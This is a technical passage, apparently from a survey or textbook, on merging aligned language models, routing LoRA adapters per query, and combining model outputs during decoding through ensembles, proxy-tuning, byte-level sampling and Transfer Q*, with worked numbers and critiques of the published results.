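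Aligned models can be merged in the same way, with preferences in place of tasks. Alexandre Ramé and colleagues proposed this in 2023 under the name rewarded soups, after "model soups", an earlier name for averages of fine-tuned models. The developer starts from one instruction-tuned model and runs RLHF separately for each reward, such as helpfulness or brevity. The user then chooses a mixture:

θ = μθ₁ + (1 − μ)θ₂

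At μ = 1 the model follows only the first preference, and lower values shift the balance toward the second. With merging, a developer can offer eleven settings, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, by training two models instead of eleven.

A simple case shows why the intermediate models might be good. Suppose that each reward falls in proportion to the squared distance from the weights that maximise it, so that r₁ = c₁ − k‖θ − θ₁‖² and r₂ = c₂ − k‖θ − θ₂‖². The mixed reward μr₁ + (1 − μ)r₂ then has its maximum exactly at μθ₁ + (1 − μ)θ₂. Real rewards are less regular, and if the first falls more steeply than the second, the best point lies closer to θ₁ than this, which is a reason to test several values of μ. Such testing also works when the components' own rewards are hidden, provided that the user can score the results with a target reward.

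Personalised soups, also from 2023, extend the idea to individual users. The developer divides preferences into dimensions, each with two opposite options. For example, a user may want simple or expert explanations, short or detailed answers, and a friendly or unfriendly tone. Six models, one per option, cover all eight combinations, because the user can average the weights of the three that apply. With ten dimensions, twenty models would cover 1,024 combinations, but each chosen model would contribute only one-tenth of the average, so the effect of each preference may be too weak to notice.

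In both methods, the developer trains the component models from the same starting point so that they can be merged. A user who averages two unrelated aligned models has less reason to expect a smooth transition between them. Even when the merge succeeds, the merged model strikes the same balance for every prompt. For example, a patient who asks what a charge means gets the same compromise between detail and brevity as one who asks for a total.

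### Merging whatever is on the Hub

Researchers first tested most merging methods on specialist models they had trained for clearly separate tasks. Hitit and colleagues instead tested merging on models that people had published, using twelve public fine-tuned versions of each of four base models (Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 4B and Qwen3 8B). The Llama 3.2 pool included a smart-home assistant, an evaluator of pitches from the television show *Shark Tank*, a safety specialist and a model whose maker had removed its tendency to refuse requests.

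For each base, the team drew fifteen random subsets of two, four, six, eight and ten models and used every method to merge each subset, as well as all twelve models together. They scored the results on sixteen standard tests of knowledge and reasoning. Besides the methods above, they tried Model Stock and Subspace Boosting. Model Stock moves from the base towards the average of the models by an amount that depends on how similar the models' updates are. Subspace Boosting raises the smaller singular values of a merged update. The table gives the average change in accuracy relative to the base model, in percentage points.

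| Method | 2 models | 4 models | 8 models | 12 models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Task arithmetic | −0.02 | +0.50 | +0.87 | +1.02 |
| Model Stock | +0.02 | +0.06 | +0.10 | +0.13 |
| TIES | +0.11 | +0.14 | +0.17 | +0.13 |
| Task arithmetic with Subspace Boosting | −4.52 | −2.55 | +0.43 | +1.07 |
| TIES with Subspace Boosting | +0.06 | +0.22 | +0.32 | +0.36 |
| TSV-Merge | −1.41 | −1.75 | −2.00 | −2.36 |
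| Iso-C | −0.47 | −1.23 | −2.70 | −5.36 |

On average, the individual models scored 1.1 points below their own base, and only a quarter beat it. With task arithmetic, every merge of six or more models beat the base. The fifteen results are less conclusive than independent ones would be, because any two sets of ten drawn from twelve models have at least eight in common.

The study's "task arithmetic" is really averaging, because MergeKit, the open-source program the team used, divides by the sum of the coefficients unless the user switches this off. When the team switched it off, accuracy fell quickly as λ rose. The geometry of the task vectors explains the difference. Most pairs were almost perpendicular, with a cosine similarity close to zero, although one pair of Llama 3.1 models reached 0.52. If n perpendicular vectors have the same length ℓ, their sum has length ℓ√n and their average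 has length ℓ/√n. For twelve models, these lengths are about 3.5ℓ and 0.29ℓ. Averaging therefore keeps the merged model close to the base and is unlikely to damage its abilities, but it includes only a twelfth of each specialist's change.

Model Stock is even more conservative. It moves the weights a fraction t = N cos θ / (1 + (N − 1) cos θ) of the way from the base model to the average, where θ is the typical angle between the N task vectors. With twelve models and a cosine of 0.01, t is about 0.11, so the merged model is almost the same as the base model.

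The study concludes that task arithmetic reliably improves on the base and on all the individual models, but its figures don't establish the second part. They compare the merges with one fine-tuned model per base, which the study describes as the best in its pool. In the two Qwen3 pools, this model scored below the base (54.5 against 55.3, and 58.1 against 58.8), yet the study also reports that a quarter of the models in one pool and a third in the other beat the base. The comparison model can't have been the best in those pools, so beating it meant little. In the Llama 3.2 pool, the comparison model was only 0.1 points better than the base. In the Llama 3.1 pool, it scored 59.0 against 56.9 for the base, and no merge of four or more models matched it. A user able to test the twelve Llama 3.1 models should have kept the best one instead of merging.

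The poor results of TSV-Merge and Iso-C may partly reflect their settings. Both moved the weights much further from the base than the other methods did, and Hitit and colleagues say this probably caused the damage. They ran both at λ = 1 and report no smaller values, although they tuned λ for TIES down to 0.1. Huang and colleagues chose the strength using validation data, and in their experiment TSV-Merge did better than ordinary TIES.

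The result also depends on which kinds of specialist are merged. Hitit and colleagues also merged three mathematics models and three medical models from each Qwen3 base. With most methods, the merge of all six scored about as well in each domain as a merge of only that domain's three models.

All sixteen tests measure general ability. They don't cover refusals or the task the smart-home assistant was made for, so the results don't show whether a merged model is good at a specialist's own task or how merging affects safety.

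### Two checks before a merge

Some of the damage blamed on merging comes from faulty components. Aharon, Glazer and Aharon (2026), in *Audit Before You Merge*, propose two checks for public adapters. An adapter's configuration file must name the user's exact base model, including the version. Its total change to the weights, measured as the square root of the sum of all squared entries, must also be more than 1.

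The team examined six adapters listed for Llama 3.1 8B-Instruct and rejected two. One, advertised for code, had a size of 0.02 and did almost nothing. The other's configuration file named Llama 3, although its page on the Hub listed it as compatible with Llama 3.1. The team merged the remaining four, which covered mathematics, code, general language tasks and medicine, and tested the results on GSM8K (1,319 school mathematics problems), HumanEval (164 programming problems) and MATH-500 (500 harder mathematics problems). The scores are percentages of correct answers.

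| Method | GSM8K | HumanEval | MATH-500 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No merge | 70.7 | 62.8 | 15.4 |
| Naive merging | 60.3 | 44.5 | 14.2 |
| Task arithmetic, λ = 0.5 | 70.5 | 56.1 | 17.0 |
| TIES | 71.2 | 54.3 | 17.2 |
| DARE | 62.2 | 45.7 | 14.4 |
| MagMax | 68.5 | 52.4 | 16.8 |

MagMax takes the entry with the largest absolute value for each weight, which in the three-weight example would give (0.6, 0.5, 0.05). Naive merging lowered the GSM8K score by ten points, and halving the coefficients recovered nearly all of the loss. DARE's result is unsurprising because Aharon and colleagues added the thinned vectors at full strength, so the expected update was the same as in naive merging.

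Task arithmetic did well by preserving the base model's abilities, since the adapters had few new ones to add. The code adapter on its own scored 59.8 on HumanEval, below the unmodified model. The mathematics adapter gained one point on MATH-500 but lost almost five on GSM8K. The general adapter also lost about five on GSM8K, even though its change to the weights was about one-fifteenth the size of the mathematics adapter's. The size of the weight change is therefore a poor guide to how much an adapter will affect the model, and the second check detects only adapters that are practically empty.

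To test the effect of the two rejected adapters, the team substituted them for the code and medical adapters. In this set of runs, the naive merge of the four approved adapters scored 61.5 on GSM8K, about nine points below the base model. The merge with the two rejected adapters scored 49.1, nearly 22 points below the base model. Almost all of the extra loss came from the Llama 3 adapter. Adding it as a fifth adapter to the approved four lowered the score to 38.1, while adding the nearly empty one instead gave 61.2.

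Aharon and colleagues attribute this to the wrong base model, which is plausible. But the adapter also made by far the largest change of the six, with a size of 46 compared with 16.6 for the next largest, and they did not test it on Llama 3 itself, where it might have done similar damage. The problem was hard to notice because, on ten short prompts, the adapter changed the model's predictions no more than a normal adapter would. Someone who tried it briefly might have kept it.

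Adapters made for a different base also account for most of the failures in the audit's sample of 80 public adapters. None of the 40 Mistral adapters had version 0.3, the one the team was looking for, listed as its base. Almost all were listed for 0.1 or 0.2, and they may work well with those versions. Aharon and colleagues also point out that Liu and colleagues screened their large pool of public adapters only for wrong shapes and invalid numbers, which would not reveal an adapter made for Llama 3. Some adapters in that pool may therefore have been unsuitable.

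Checking the adapters made more difference here than changing the merging method. A merge that removes from each adapter any directions that earlier ones have already used gained two points over naive merging, while replacing the two rejected adapters gained eleven or twelve. Tuning the coefficients separately also did not improve on a single value of 0.5. A search on 200 GSM8K problems produced coefficients of −0.5 for the mathematics adapter and 1 for the others, but the resulting merge scored 67.2 on the full test.

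The checks don't measure how well an adapter performs. On Mistral 7B, two adapters passed, one for mathematics and one for general tasks. The base model scored 49.8 on GSM8K, the mathematics adapter alone scored 52.7, the general adapter alone scored 36.5, and the two combined by task arithmetic scored 49.2. The user would have done better on these problems with only the mathematics adapter.

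## Choosing adapters for each query

A user who expects only mathematics questions can load just a mathematics adapter, but a system that receives mixed queries has to choose. Routing keeps the adapters separate and makes this choice for each query, or even for each token. In a layer with weight matrix W and input x, the output becomes

h = Wx + w₁ΔW₁x + … + w_KΔW_Kx

where ΔWᵢ = sBᵢAᵢ is the change that adapter i makes. K is the number of adapters chosen, often three, and the weights w₁, …, w_K usually add up to 1. Unlike a merged model, a router could give the clinic's Portuguese adapter most of the weight for a greeting and its medical adapter most of the weight for a question about a blood test.

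Choosing adapters for each query does not always work better than choosing them once per task. In *Instance-Level Dynamic LoRAs Composition for Cross-Task Generalization* (2024), a method that picks and weights adapters for each input beat LoraHub, which fits one combination of adapters per task, on 16 of 27 tasks.

Many routers are small networks that a developer trains on examples of every adapter's task, as Morrison and colleagues did for their four experts. This suits a fixed set of adapters, but the developer typically has to retrain the router whenever someone adds a new one. LoraRetriever, Arrow and LORAUTER can accept new adapters without retraining.

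### Matching the query to training examples

LoraRetriever treats each adapter like a document in a search engine. Zhao, Gan and colleagues (2024), in *LoraRetriever*, describe the procedure:

1. Take about a dozen examples from each adapter's training data.
2. Turn each example into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and average them to get one embedding per adapter.
3. Embed the incoming query and compute its cosine similarity to every adapter's embedding.
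4. Load the most similar adapters and combine them.

Ordinary embeddings mostly reflect what a text is about, so a film review to translate and a film review to classify can have similar embeddings even though they need different adapters. Zhao and colleagues therefore trained the embedding model further, bringing examples of the same task closer together and pushing examples of different tasks apart. They used only 40% of their tasks for this training, to check that the model could handle adapters for tasks outside its training data.

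The pool had 48 adapters for Llama 2, each trained on a different Flan task. The trained embedding model ranked the right adapter first for 63% of queries and in the top three for 89%. Without the extra training, the figures were 61% and 79%. One reason to use three adapters is therefore that the top-ranked one may be wrong.

### Adding outputs or averaging factors

One obvious way to combine the three adapters is to run each separately and average their outputs. Another is to average their small matrices A and B to make a single adapter. Zhao and colleagues tried both on Llama 2 7B. The table gives the scores on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one text follows from another. Each task's own adapter scored 72.3.

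| Method | Own adapter in the pool | Own adapter removed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Best-ranked adapter only | 70.0 | 60.6 |
| Three adapters, outputs averaged | 67.9 | 64.3 |
| Three adapters, matrices averaged | 51.4 | 53.8 |

Averaging the matrices did much worse because of the mixed terms that also affect LoraHub. With three adapters, multiplying the averaged matrices gives nine products, six of which combine matrices from different adapters. Each adapter's own product has a ninth of its original strength, compared with a third when the outputs are averaged. In a mixed product, a Portuguese word might trigger a change meant for medical terms. The two methods would give the same result if all three adapters had the same A, but separately trained adapters generally have different ones.

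Working with outputs has no advantage beyond this. D Souza, Jackson and colleagues (2026), in *LoRAWeaver*, point out that mixing outputs with fixed weights is mathematically identical to adding the full products BA. A router of this kind in effect temporarily merges the adapters for each query, without building the large matrices.

The table also shows that a single adapter is enough when the pool contains one made for the task, since the other two mostly dilute it. Otherwise, a mixture of related adapters is safer than any one of them. *Retrieval-Augmented Mixture of LoRA Experts for Uploadable Machine Learning* (2024) extends LoraRetriever with a learned weighting that gives the ideal adapter more influence when it is present.

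### Matching hidden states to adapter weights

People who publish adapters rarely share the training data that LoraRetriever needs. *Towards Modular LLMs by Building and Reusing a Library of LoRAs* (Ostapenko, Su and colleagues, 2024) presents Arrow, a method that uses only the adapters' weights. It relies on the singular value decomposition introduced for merging. An adapter responds most strongly to v₁, the input pattern that belongs to its largest singular value. Arrow computes v₁ once for every adapter at every layer.

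Each layer receives a list of numbers for each token, called the hidden state h. Arrow scores each adapter as |v₁ · h|, keeps the few highest scores and turns them into weights. It takes the absolute value because v₁ and −v₁ describe the same piece equally well. For example, if h is (3, 1), an adapter with v₁ = (0.6, 0.8) scores 2.6 and one with v₁ = (0.8, −0.6) scores 1.8, which gives them weights of about 0.69 and 0.31. The chosen adapters can differ between tokens and between layers.

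This assumes that an adapter responds more strongly to text from its own task. Ostapenko and colleagues found that their adapters did, but response size can be a poor guide in other pools. When D Souza and colleagues selected among Zhao's 48 adapters by the size of each adapter's output, the average score was 13.3 points lower than with their own method, LoRAWeaver. LoRAWeaver compares the direction of an adapter's output for the query with its direction for 20 examples of the adapter's task, so it again needs examples from each task. *LoRA on the Go* (2025) needs no examples. It runs the query once with all the adapters attached and scores each adapter by the size of its output or by how concentrated that output is.

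To test Arrow, Ostapenko and colleagues trained a library of adapters, one for each of 256 Flan tasks. They did this for Phi-2, a Microsoft model with 2.8 billion parameters, and for Mistral 7B. They then measured accuracy on ten other tasks, including common-sense questions, school science and programming. They had removed tasks that overlapped with these ten from the training set.

| System | Phi-2 | Mistral 7B |
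| --- | --- | --- |
| Base model | 63.8 | 59.5 |
| One adapter trained on all 256 tasks | 65.5 | 63.1 |
| 256 adapters, equal weights | 64.8 | 61.9 |
| 256 adapters, Arrow | 66.6 | 64.4 |
| 10 adapters for groups of tasks, equal weights | 67.1 | 64.6 |
| 10 adapters for groups of tasks, Arrow | 67.4 | 63.9 |

Separately trained adapters routed by Arrow did slightly better than one adapter trained on all the data, a surprising result in 2024. For Mistral, however, more than half of the gain over the base model came from two sets of multiple-choice science questions. Many Flan tasks are also multiple-choice, so part of what transferred was probably how to answer in that format.

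The last two rows come from a library with one adapter for each group of similar tasks. To form the groups, the team first trained the 256 adapters briefly and grouped tasks whose adapters had similar weights. They then trained one adapter per group. Routing made little difference with this library, and on Mistral it lowered the score. This approach requires all the data in one place, so it can't be applied to adapters that other people have already published.

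The library was also useful for training new adapters. On twelve further tasks, with a tenth of the training data, a Phi-2 adapter scored 53.9 when trained from scratch and 62.5 when initialised with the average of the library's 256 adapters. With all the data, the scores were 75.5 and 76.9. Liu and colleagues found little such benefit from public adapters, which vary far more in quality.

### Matching the query to tasks

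LORAUTER, from Dhasade, Kermarrec and colleagues (2026), in *Effective LoRA Adapter Routing using Task Representations*, finds out what each adapter is good at by testing it:

1. Collect a set of reference tasks, each with up to 200 labelled validation examples.
2. Test the adapters on every reference task and record the best one for each.
3. Embed some of each task's examples and average them to get one embedding per task.
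4. Embed the incoming query, find the three most similar tasks, and mix the outputs of the adapters recorded for them.

The adapter that LORAUTER records for a task may have been trained for a different task. For example, if a question-answering adapter scores highest on a set of common-sense problems, LORAUTER uses it for queries similar to those problems.

LoraRetriever gives its chosen adapters equal weight, whereas LORAUTER gives more weight to closer matches. If s₁, s₂, … are the similarities between the query and the chosen tasks, the weight of adapter i is

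wᵢ = exp(sᵢ/τ) / (exp(s₁/τ) + exp(s₂/τ) + …)

A lower temperature τ gives more weight to the best match. Dhasade and colleagues set τ to 0.2. With two tasks at similarities of 0.8 and 0.6, the exponentials are then e⁴ = 54.6 and e³ = 20.1, so the weights are 0.73 and 0.27. At a temperature of 1, the weights would be 0.55 and 0.45.

The weights in this formula depend only on the difference between the similarities. Two tasks with similarities of 0.3 and 0.1 would also get weights of 0.73 and 0.27, even though neither has much in common with the query. The weights always add up to 1, so LORAUTER can't fall back on the base model when nothing in the pool fits.

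### Successive halving

In step 2, testing 48 adapters on 200 examples requires 9,600 answers for each reference task. LORAUTER uses successive halving to reduce this number, testing adapters in rounds much like the method Kahana and colleagues proposed for finding neglected models.

Suppose all 48 adapters first answer 25 questions each, then the best 24 answer 50, the best 12 answer 100 and the best 6 answer 200. Each round takes 1,200 answers, so the total is 4,800, half the full amount. In tests on stored answers, Dhasade and colleagues got close to the best achievable result with less than half the evaluations that equal testing needed.

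A large public pool still requires a lot of testing. Fully testing 1,567 adapters on 48 tasks could take about 15 million answers, and halving that leaves more than 7 million. But the testing happens only once, before any user sends a query, and the adapters can be tested in parallel.

### What each method needs

In the table, N is the number of adapters, T is the number of reference tasks and L is the number of places in the network where an adapter acts. MoLE is a router trained on task data.

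| Method | What it needs | Comparisons |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MoLE | Training for each set of adapters | N × L |
| LoraRetriever | A dozen or so training examples per adapter | N per query |
| Arrow | The adapters' weights | N × L per token |
| LORAUTER | Labelled examples of each reference task | T per query |

Zhao's adapters act at 64 places in Llama 2 7B. With 48 of them, LoraRetriever makes 48 comparisons per query, while Arrow would make 48 at each place, or 3,072, for every token. With 1,567 adapters, Arrow would make about 100,000 comparisons per token. Each comparison multiplies 4,096 pairs of numbers, so together they would take 0.4 billion multiplications, roughly 6% of what the model itself does for a token. Memory may be the greater problem, because Arrow might choose any adapter for any token. One of Zhao's adapters takes 6.3 megabytes at 16-bit precision, so 1,567 of that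 size would take nearly 10 gigabytes.

Methods that run the query through every adapter become noticeably slower as the number of adapters grows. LoRAWeaver took about 0.006 seconds per adapter, or 0.29 seconds for 48. At the same rate, 1,567 adapters would delay each answer by more than nine seconds.

Dhasade and colleagues say that LORAUTER needs neither training nor the adapters' training data. However, they tested it with an embedding model that Zhao and colleagues had trained on examples from some of the same 48 tasks. A user with a very different pool of adapters might have to train another embedding model or accept less accurate matching.

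The clinic cannot use LoraRetriever, because nobody knows what the clinic's three components were trained on. If those components were adapters, Arrow would work, and so would LORAUTER with the forty conversations as one of its reference tasks.

### LORAUTER's results

Dhasade and colleagues tested LORAUTER on Zhao's benchmark of 48 tasks, with about 50 test questions per task. They divided each score by the score of the task's own adapter and averaged the results over ten categories. When the pool included the task's own adapter, LORAUTER reached 101.2% on Llama 2 7B and 98.8% on Llama 2 13B, compared with 92.9% and 95.6% for LoraRetriever. Most of LORAUTER's advantage came from its weighting, since LoraRetriever with the same weights reached 98.6% and 99.1%.

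LORAUTER's average of 101.2% depends heavily on one category, working out what a pronoun refers to, which has only 100 questions. LORAUTER scored 63 there, while the tasks' own adapters scored 51, about what guessing between two answers would give. Without this category, the average is 98.7%, so the 101.2% does not mean that LORAUTER generally beats an adapter made for the task. A system that knew the task and used the single adapter with the best validation score would reach 104.4% on the 7B model, so a task's own adapter is not the upper limit either.

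To test unseen tasks, the team removed the query's own task and its adapter. LORAUTER then reached 88.4% on the 7B model, 5.2 points more than LoraRetriever. On the 13B model it led by only 0.9 points, 86.8% to 85.9%. Part of the 7B lead seems to come from a copying error. Dhasade and colleagues give LoraRetriever's score on unseen natural language inference tasks as 56.5, while Zhao and colleagues reported 64.3. Using the original figure reduces the lead to about four points.

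With only the adapter removed and the task's validation examples kept, LORAUTER's result rose to 92.7%. But a user with up to 200 labelled examples could train an adapter for the target task instead.

The team then replaced Zhao's adapters with 1,567 public ones for Llama 2 7B, without knowing how they had been trained. They report 85.7% on unseen tasks, only 2.7 points below the curated pool. The scores they list by category don't support that figure, because they average about 81% when calculated in the way that reproduces the team's other results. Translation fell from 12.9 to 5.2 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with a reference translation. The public adapters remain useful for classifying text and answering multiple-choice questions, but some may have been trained on tasks that the test counts as unseen.

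With both pools combined, the score on unseen tasks was 89.6%, so including more than 1,500 adapters of unknown quality did no harm. This is because adapters that fail the validation tests are never used.

### How new the unseen tasks are

Removing a task's adapter from the pool leaves the adapters for closely related tasks. For example, two of the benchmark's 48 tasks come from MNLI, a natural language inference dataset, and differ only in where the texts come from. With the adapter for one of them removed, LORAUTER scored 94 on that task, compared with 92 for the task's own adapter. On SQuAD 2.0, where the model must recognise questions that a passage doesn't answer, LORAUTER scored 14, compared with 62 for the task's own adapter. The pool still had an adapter for the first version of SQuAD, but every question in that version has an answer.

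A better test removes whole categories. Han, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *HiLoRA*, did this with 50 adapters for Llama 2 7B. Their method, HiLoRA, splits each adapter into rank-one components, each consisting of one row of A and the matching column of B. An adapter of rank 6 has six. HiLoRA works in two stages:

1. For each query, it compares the query's embedding with the spread of embeddings from 20 training examples per adapter. It selects one or two adapters if the match is good and more if it is poor, up to 11 in the experiments.
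2. For each token, it uses only some of the selected adapters' components, preferring those whose row of A gives the largest value when multiplied by the token's hidden state. Overall, it uses 40% of the components.

HiLoRA averaged 63.4 across ten natural language inference tasks when the pool contained adapters for only five of them, compared with 65.1 for the tasks' own adapters and 57.0 for LoraRetriever. When Han and colleagues removed all the natural language inference adapters from the pool, HiLoRA's score fell to 46.5.

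They repeated this for ten categories, removing one at a time. Averaged over the ten, HiLoRA scored 44.2, against 55.3 for the tasks' own adapters. Averaging the outputs of all the remaining adapters, without routing, scored 42.2. LoraRetriever scored 40.6 and Arrow 40.3. When no adapter is close to the task, choosing carefully gains at most about two points over using all the adapters, and picking only a few can be worse. HiLoRA also generated text 7% to 30% more slowly than some simpler routers.

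Han and colleagues don't report how Llama 2 did without adapters, so their results can't show whether distant adapters help at all. D Souza and colleagues include this baseline. On a set of hard reasoning puzzles, Llama 2 7B scored 39.3 alone and 40.5 with LoRAWeaver, while most other routers lowered the score. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, LoRAWeaver raised the score from 30.2 to 47.9. Adapters for translation or sentiment are unlikely to have added that much knowledge. They probably taught the model to give its answer in the form that the test accepts, which would also explain why Llama 2 scored zero on two mathematics tests alone and only about 4 with the adapters.

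Phi-2, Mistral 7B and Llama 2 all date from 2023. Newer models that already follow instructions have less to gain from such adapters. Han and colleagues saw this with FLAN-T5-large, which Google had already trained on Flan tasks. In most categories, the tasks' own adapters, HiLoRA and a plain average of all the other adapters scored within a few points of each other.

D Souza and colleagues also tried a newer model, Llama 3.1 8B, with four adapters they had trained for Chinese, Spanish, Russian and mathematics. The router chose two for each query. On school mathematics problems, accuracy rose from 15.6% to 66.4% in Russian and from 44.0% to 71.6% in Spanish. But the team had trained an adapter for each skill, so only the combination was new. They did not compare the result with the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B.

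## Combining aligned models while the text is generated

Merging and adapter routing add up changes to weights, so they only work with components made from the same base model. Other methods leave the weights unchanged and combine the outputs of several complete models to choose each token. The models can then differ in size and design, and sometimes the user doesn't need access to their weights. The drawback is that several models have to run for every token.

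### Mixing next-token probabilities

A language model generates a response one token at a time. At each step, it uses the text so far to compute a score for every token in its vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which divides the exponential of each score by the sum of all the exponentials. The program running the model picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. With several models, the program can combine their probabilities before picking each token. All the models then continue from the same text, whichever of them supplied the last token.

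The simplest combination is an ensemble, which mixes the models in the same proportions at every token. *Review of Inference-Time Scaling Strategies* (Wang, Wang and Nie, 2025) counts ensembles among the methods that improve answers by using more computation when answering rather than in training. An ensemble can either average the models' probabilities or multiply them, and the results can be very different. Suppose the clinic's medical model gives three tokens probabilities of 0.80, 0.19 and 0.01, and its Portuguese model gives them 0.01, 0.19 and 0.80. The averages are 0.405, 0.19 and 0.405, which favour the first and third tokens even though one model gives each of them a probability of only 0.01. Multiplying the probabilities and rescaling them to add up to 1 gives about 0.15, 0.69 and 0.15, which favours the second token, the one that is plausible under both models. Adding the models'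 scores has the same effect as multiplying their probabilities.

### Proxy-tuning

Proxy-tuning, a method from 2024, uses a small fine-tuned model to steer a large one that nobody has fine-tuned. Liu, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Tuning Language Models by Proxy*, run three models on the same text: the large base model, a small base model and a fine-tuned version of the small one. They score each token as

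s = s_large + (s_tuned − s_small)

The part in brackets is the change that fine-tuning made to the small model's outputs. It resembles a task vector, but because it is a difference between outputs rather than weights, the large model only has to share a vocabulary with the small ones. Suppose there are two possible tokens, and fine-tuning the small model raised the first token's probability from 0.1 to 0.4 and lowered the second's from 0.9 to 0.6. If the large model gives them probabilities of 0.3 and 0.7, proxy-tuning multiplies the first by 4 and the second by two-thirds, then rescales the results to 0.72 and 0.28.

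One proxy-tuning experiment used the 7B chat and base versions of Meta's Llama 2 to steer the 70B base model. On average over five measures, this closed 88% of the gap between the 70B base model and Meta's own 70B chat model, but the 7B chat model alone would close about 76%. Most of the gap arose because the base model failed to respond properly to instructions, which even the 7B chat model had learned to do. On school mathematics problems, the 70B base model scored 9.6, the 7B chat model 23.0, the proxy-tuned model 32.0 and the 70B chat model 51.8, so proxy-tuning closed only about half of the gap.

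Using a Python specialist to steer a larger model usually worked worse than using the specialist directly. The 7B code model alone scored 68.9 and 53.6 on two programming tests. When it steered the 13B base model, the scores were 65.7 and 42.8, and with the 70B base model they were 70.7 and 50.6. The team attributes this to a larger model's general pretraining adding little once a smaller model has trained heavily on the domain.

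Running two 7B models beside a 70B model adds about a fifth to the computation, but running them beside a 13B model more than doubles it. Proxy-tuning also works with limited access to the large model. It improved the answers of OpenAI's GPT-3.5, whose weights are private, about recent events using only the probabilities of the model's five most likely tokens at each step. Steering a specialist with an aligned model can also restore refusals it has lost (discussed in the section on ways to keep or restore alignment).

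### Models with different vocabularies

Models from different developers usually split text into different tokens. One vocabulary may have a single token for "billing" while another needs "bill" and "ing", so the models' scores can't be added token by token. In *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time*, Hayase, Liu and colleagues (2025) avoid this problem by making every model predict the next byte. An unaccented letter takes up exactly one byte, and a byte has the same 256 possible values for every model.

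ByteSampler starts from the exact text so far, which may stop in the middle of a word. It finds the token sequences that match this text, including those whose last token runs past its end. It then adds up the probabilities of sequences with the same next byte. Suppose the text ends in "bil" and only three tokens fit: "bill" with probability 0.03, "billing" with 0.02 and "bile" with 0.01. The next byte is then "l" with probability 0.05/0.06, or 83%, and "e" with probability 17%. Once every model predicts bytes, a user can average their predictions or apply proxy-tuning across model families.

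Splitting the text so far into tokens and predicting the next one can give distorted probabilities. When Hayase and colleagues gave the OLMo 2 1B model the tokens "Hello" and " wor", it assigned "ld" a probability of about 0.0005, compared with 0.03 for " world" after "Hello" alone. The model's vocabulary has a single token for " world", so the split version never appeared in its training data. ByteSampler therefore discards any sequence that the model's own tokeniser would not produce.

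In the team's test, finding these sequences took 24.24 tokens of computation on average, compared with 23.51 for ordinary processing. The difference is small if the search happens once, at the end of a prompt. But a program that combines models byte by byte has to repeat the search for every byte, and most tokens contain several bytes, so generation is slower. The method covers byte-pair encoding, which most open models use to build their vocabularies.

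### Scoring a token by what follows it

Ensembles and proxy-tuning follow a fixed formula, whatever the user wants from the response. A user who has a target reward could instead choose the tokens that lead to a high score. But a reward model is trained to score whole responses, and a single token is neither good nor bad until the rest of the text exists. Researchers deal with this by borrowing the Q-value from reinforcement learning, which is the reward to expect in the end after making a particular choice now:

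Q^π(s, z) = the average of r(x, y) over responses y that start with the text s and the token z, and that model π then completes

Suppose the clinic's answer so far is "The charge is higher because" and the next token could be "you" or "the". If a model completes the text several times after "you" and the responses score 0.7 on average, the Q-value of "you" is 0.7 for that model. A better model's completions might score higher, so the Q-value depends on which model writes the rest. The optimal value, Q∗, is the Q-value when the best possible model writes it.

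As in RLHF, a KL penalty keeps the system close to a reference model. For a single choice of token, the KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence is

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(z) log( π(z) / π_ref(z) )

summed over all tokens z. It is zero if the two models give identical probabilities. If the reference model gives two tokens 0.5 each, a model that gives them 0.8 and 0.2 has a divergence of 0.19, and one that gives them 0.65 and 0.35 has a divergence of 0.05.

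At each step, the aim is to find the probabilities π that maximise the average of Q∗(s, z) minus α times this divergence, where α sets the weight of the penalty. The solution has a simple form. Let C be the sum of π_ref(z) exp(Q∗(s, z)/α) over all tokens, and define

π∗(z) = π_ref(z) exp(Q∗(s, z)/α) / C

Substituting this into the objective gives α log C − α KL(π ‖ π∗). The first term doesn't depend on π, and the second is never positive and reaches zero only when π = π∗. So the best choice is π∗, which raises the reference model's probabilities for tokens with high Q-values. If two tokens are equally likely under the reference model and have Q-values of 0.8 and 0.5, their probabilities become 57% and 43% when α is 1, and 95% and 5% when α is 0.1.

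### Transfer Q∗

The formula can't be used directly because Q∗ requires completions from a model that is already optimal for the target reward, which the user doesn't have. An earlier method, controlled decoding, uses completions from the unaligned reference model instead. This undervalues tokens that would lead to a good response only if a better model wrote the rest. *Transfer Q* (Chakraborty, Ghosal and colleagues, 2024) uses completions from a model that somebody else has already aligned.

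In the direct case, the model's developer aligned it to the target reward itself. The program takes the model's ten most likely next tokens. The model generates a complete response from each one, and the reward model's score for that response is the estimate of Q∗. The program multiplies each token's probability by exp(Q/α), rescales the ten results and draws the next token. The published algorithm uses one completion per candidate token, so a good token can get a low score because its completion happened to be poor.

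In the indirect case, the available model was aligned to some other reward, r₁, so its completions are not the ones that an ideal model for the target reward r would write. Transfer Q∗ corrects for this by giving more weight to completions that the ideal model would write more often. The argument that produced π∗ also applies to whole responses. If ρ₀ gives the probability of each response before alignment, and β is the weight of the penalty during alignment, training that fully succeeds with reward r₁ or r produces

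ρ₁(y) = ρ₀(y) exp(r₁(y)/β) / Z₁ and ρ_r(y) = ρ₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z₁ and Z make the probabilities add up to 1. Dividing the second by the first gives the weight of each completion:

ρ_r(y) / ρ₁(y) = exp( (r(y) − r₁(y)) / β ) × Z₁/Z

Suppose one completion scores 0.8 on the target reward and 0.5 on the model's own reward, and another scores 0.4 and 0.7. With β = 1, the weights are proportional to 1.35 and 0.74, so the estimated Q-value is 0.66 rather than the plain average of 0.6. With β = 0.1, the first completion gets about 400 times the weight of the second, and the estimate is 0.80. When the two rewards differ a lot, the estimate can therefore depend on very few completions.

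The user doesn't need to know r₁, because rearranging the first formula gives it in terms of ρ₁ and ρ₀, apart from a constant. But this requires the model from before alignment, which many developers don't publish. The formulas also assume that alignment training reached its optimum, which real training only approaches.

The team used GPT-4 to compare responses to 300 prompts in each of three direct set-ups. Transfer Q∗ won or tied 70% to 77% of comparisons with the aligned model's ordinary output, and 65% to 67% of those with an approximate version of controlled decoding. In the indirect tests, correcting the completions for the difference in rewards produced higher target rewards than treating the model as if it had been aligned to the target. The paper's theorem bounds how far the method can fall short of the optimum, but only in the direct case.

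### Collab's algorithm

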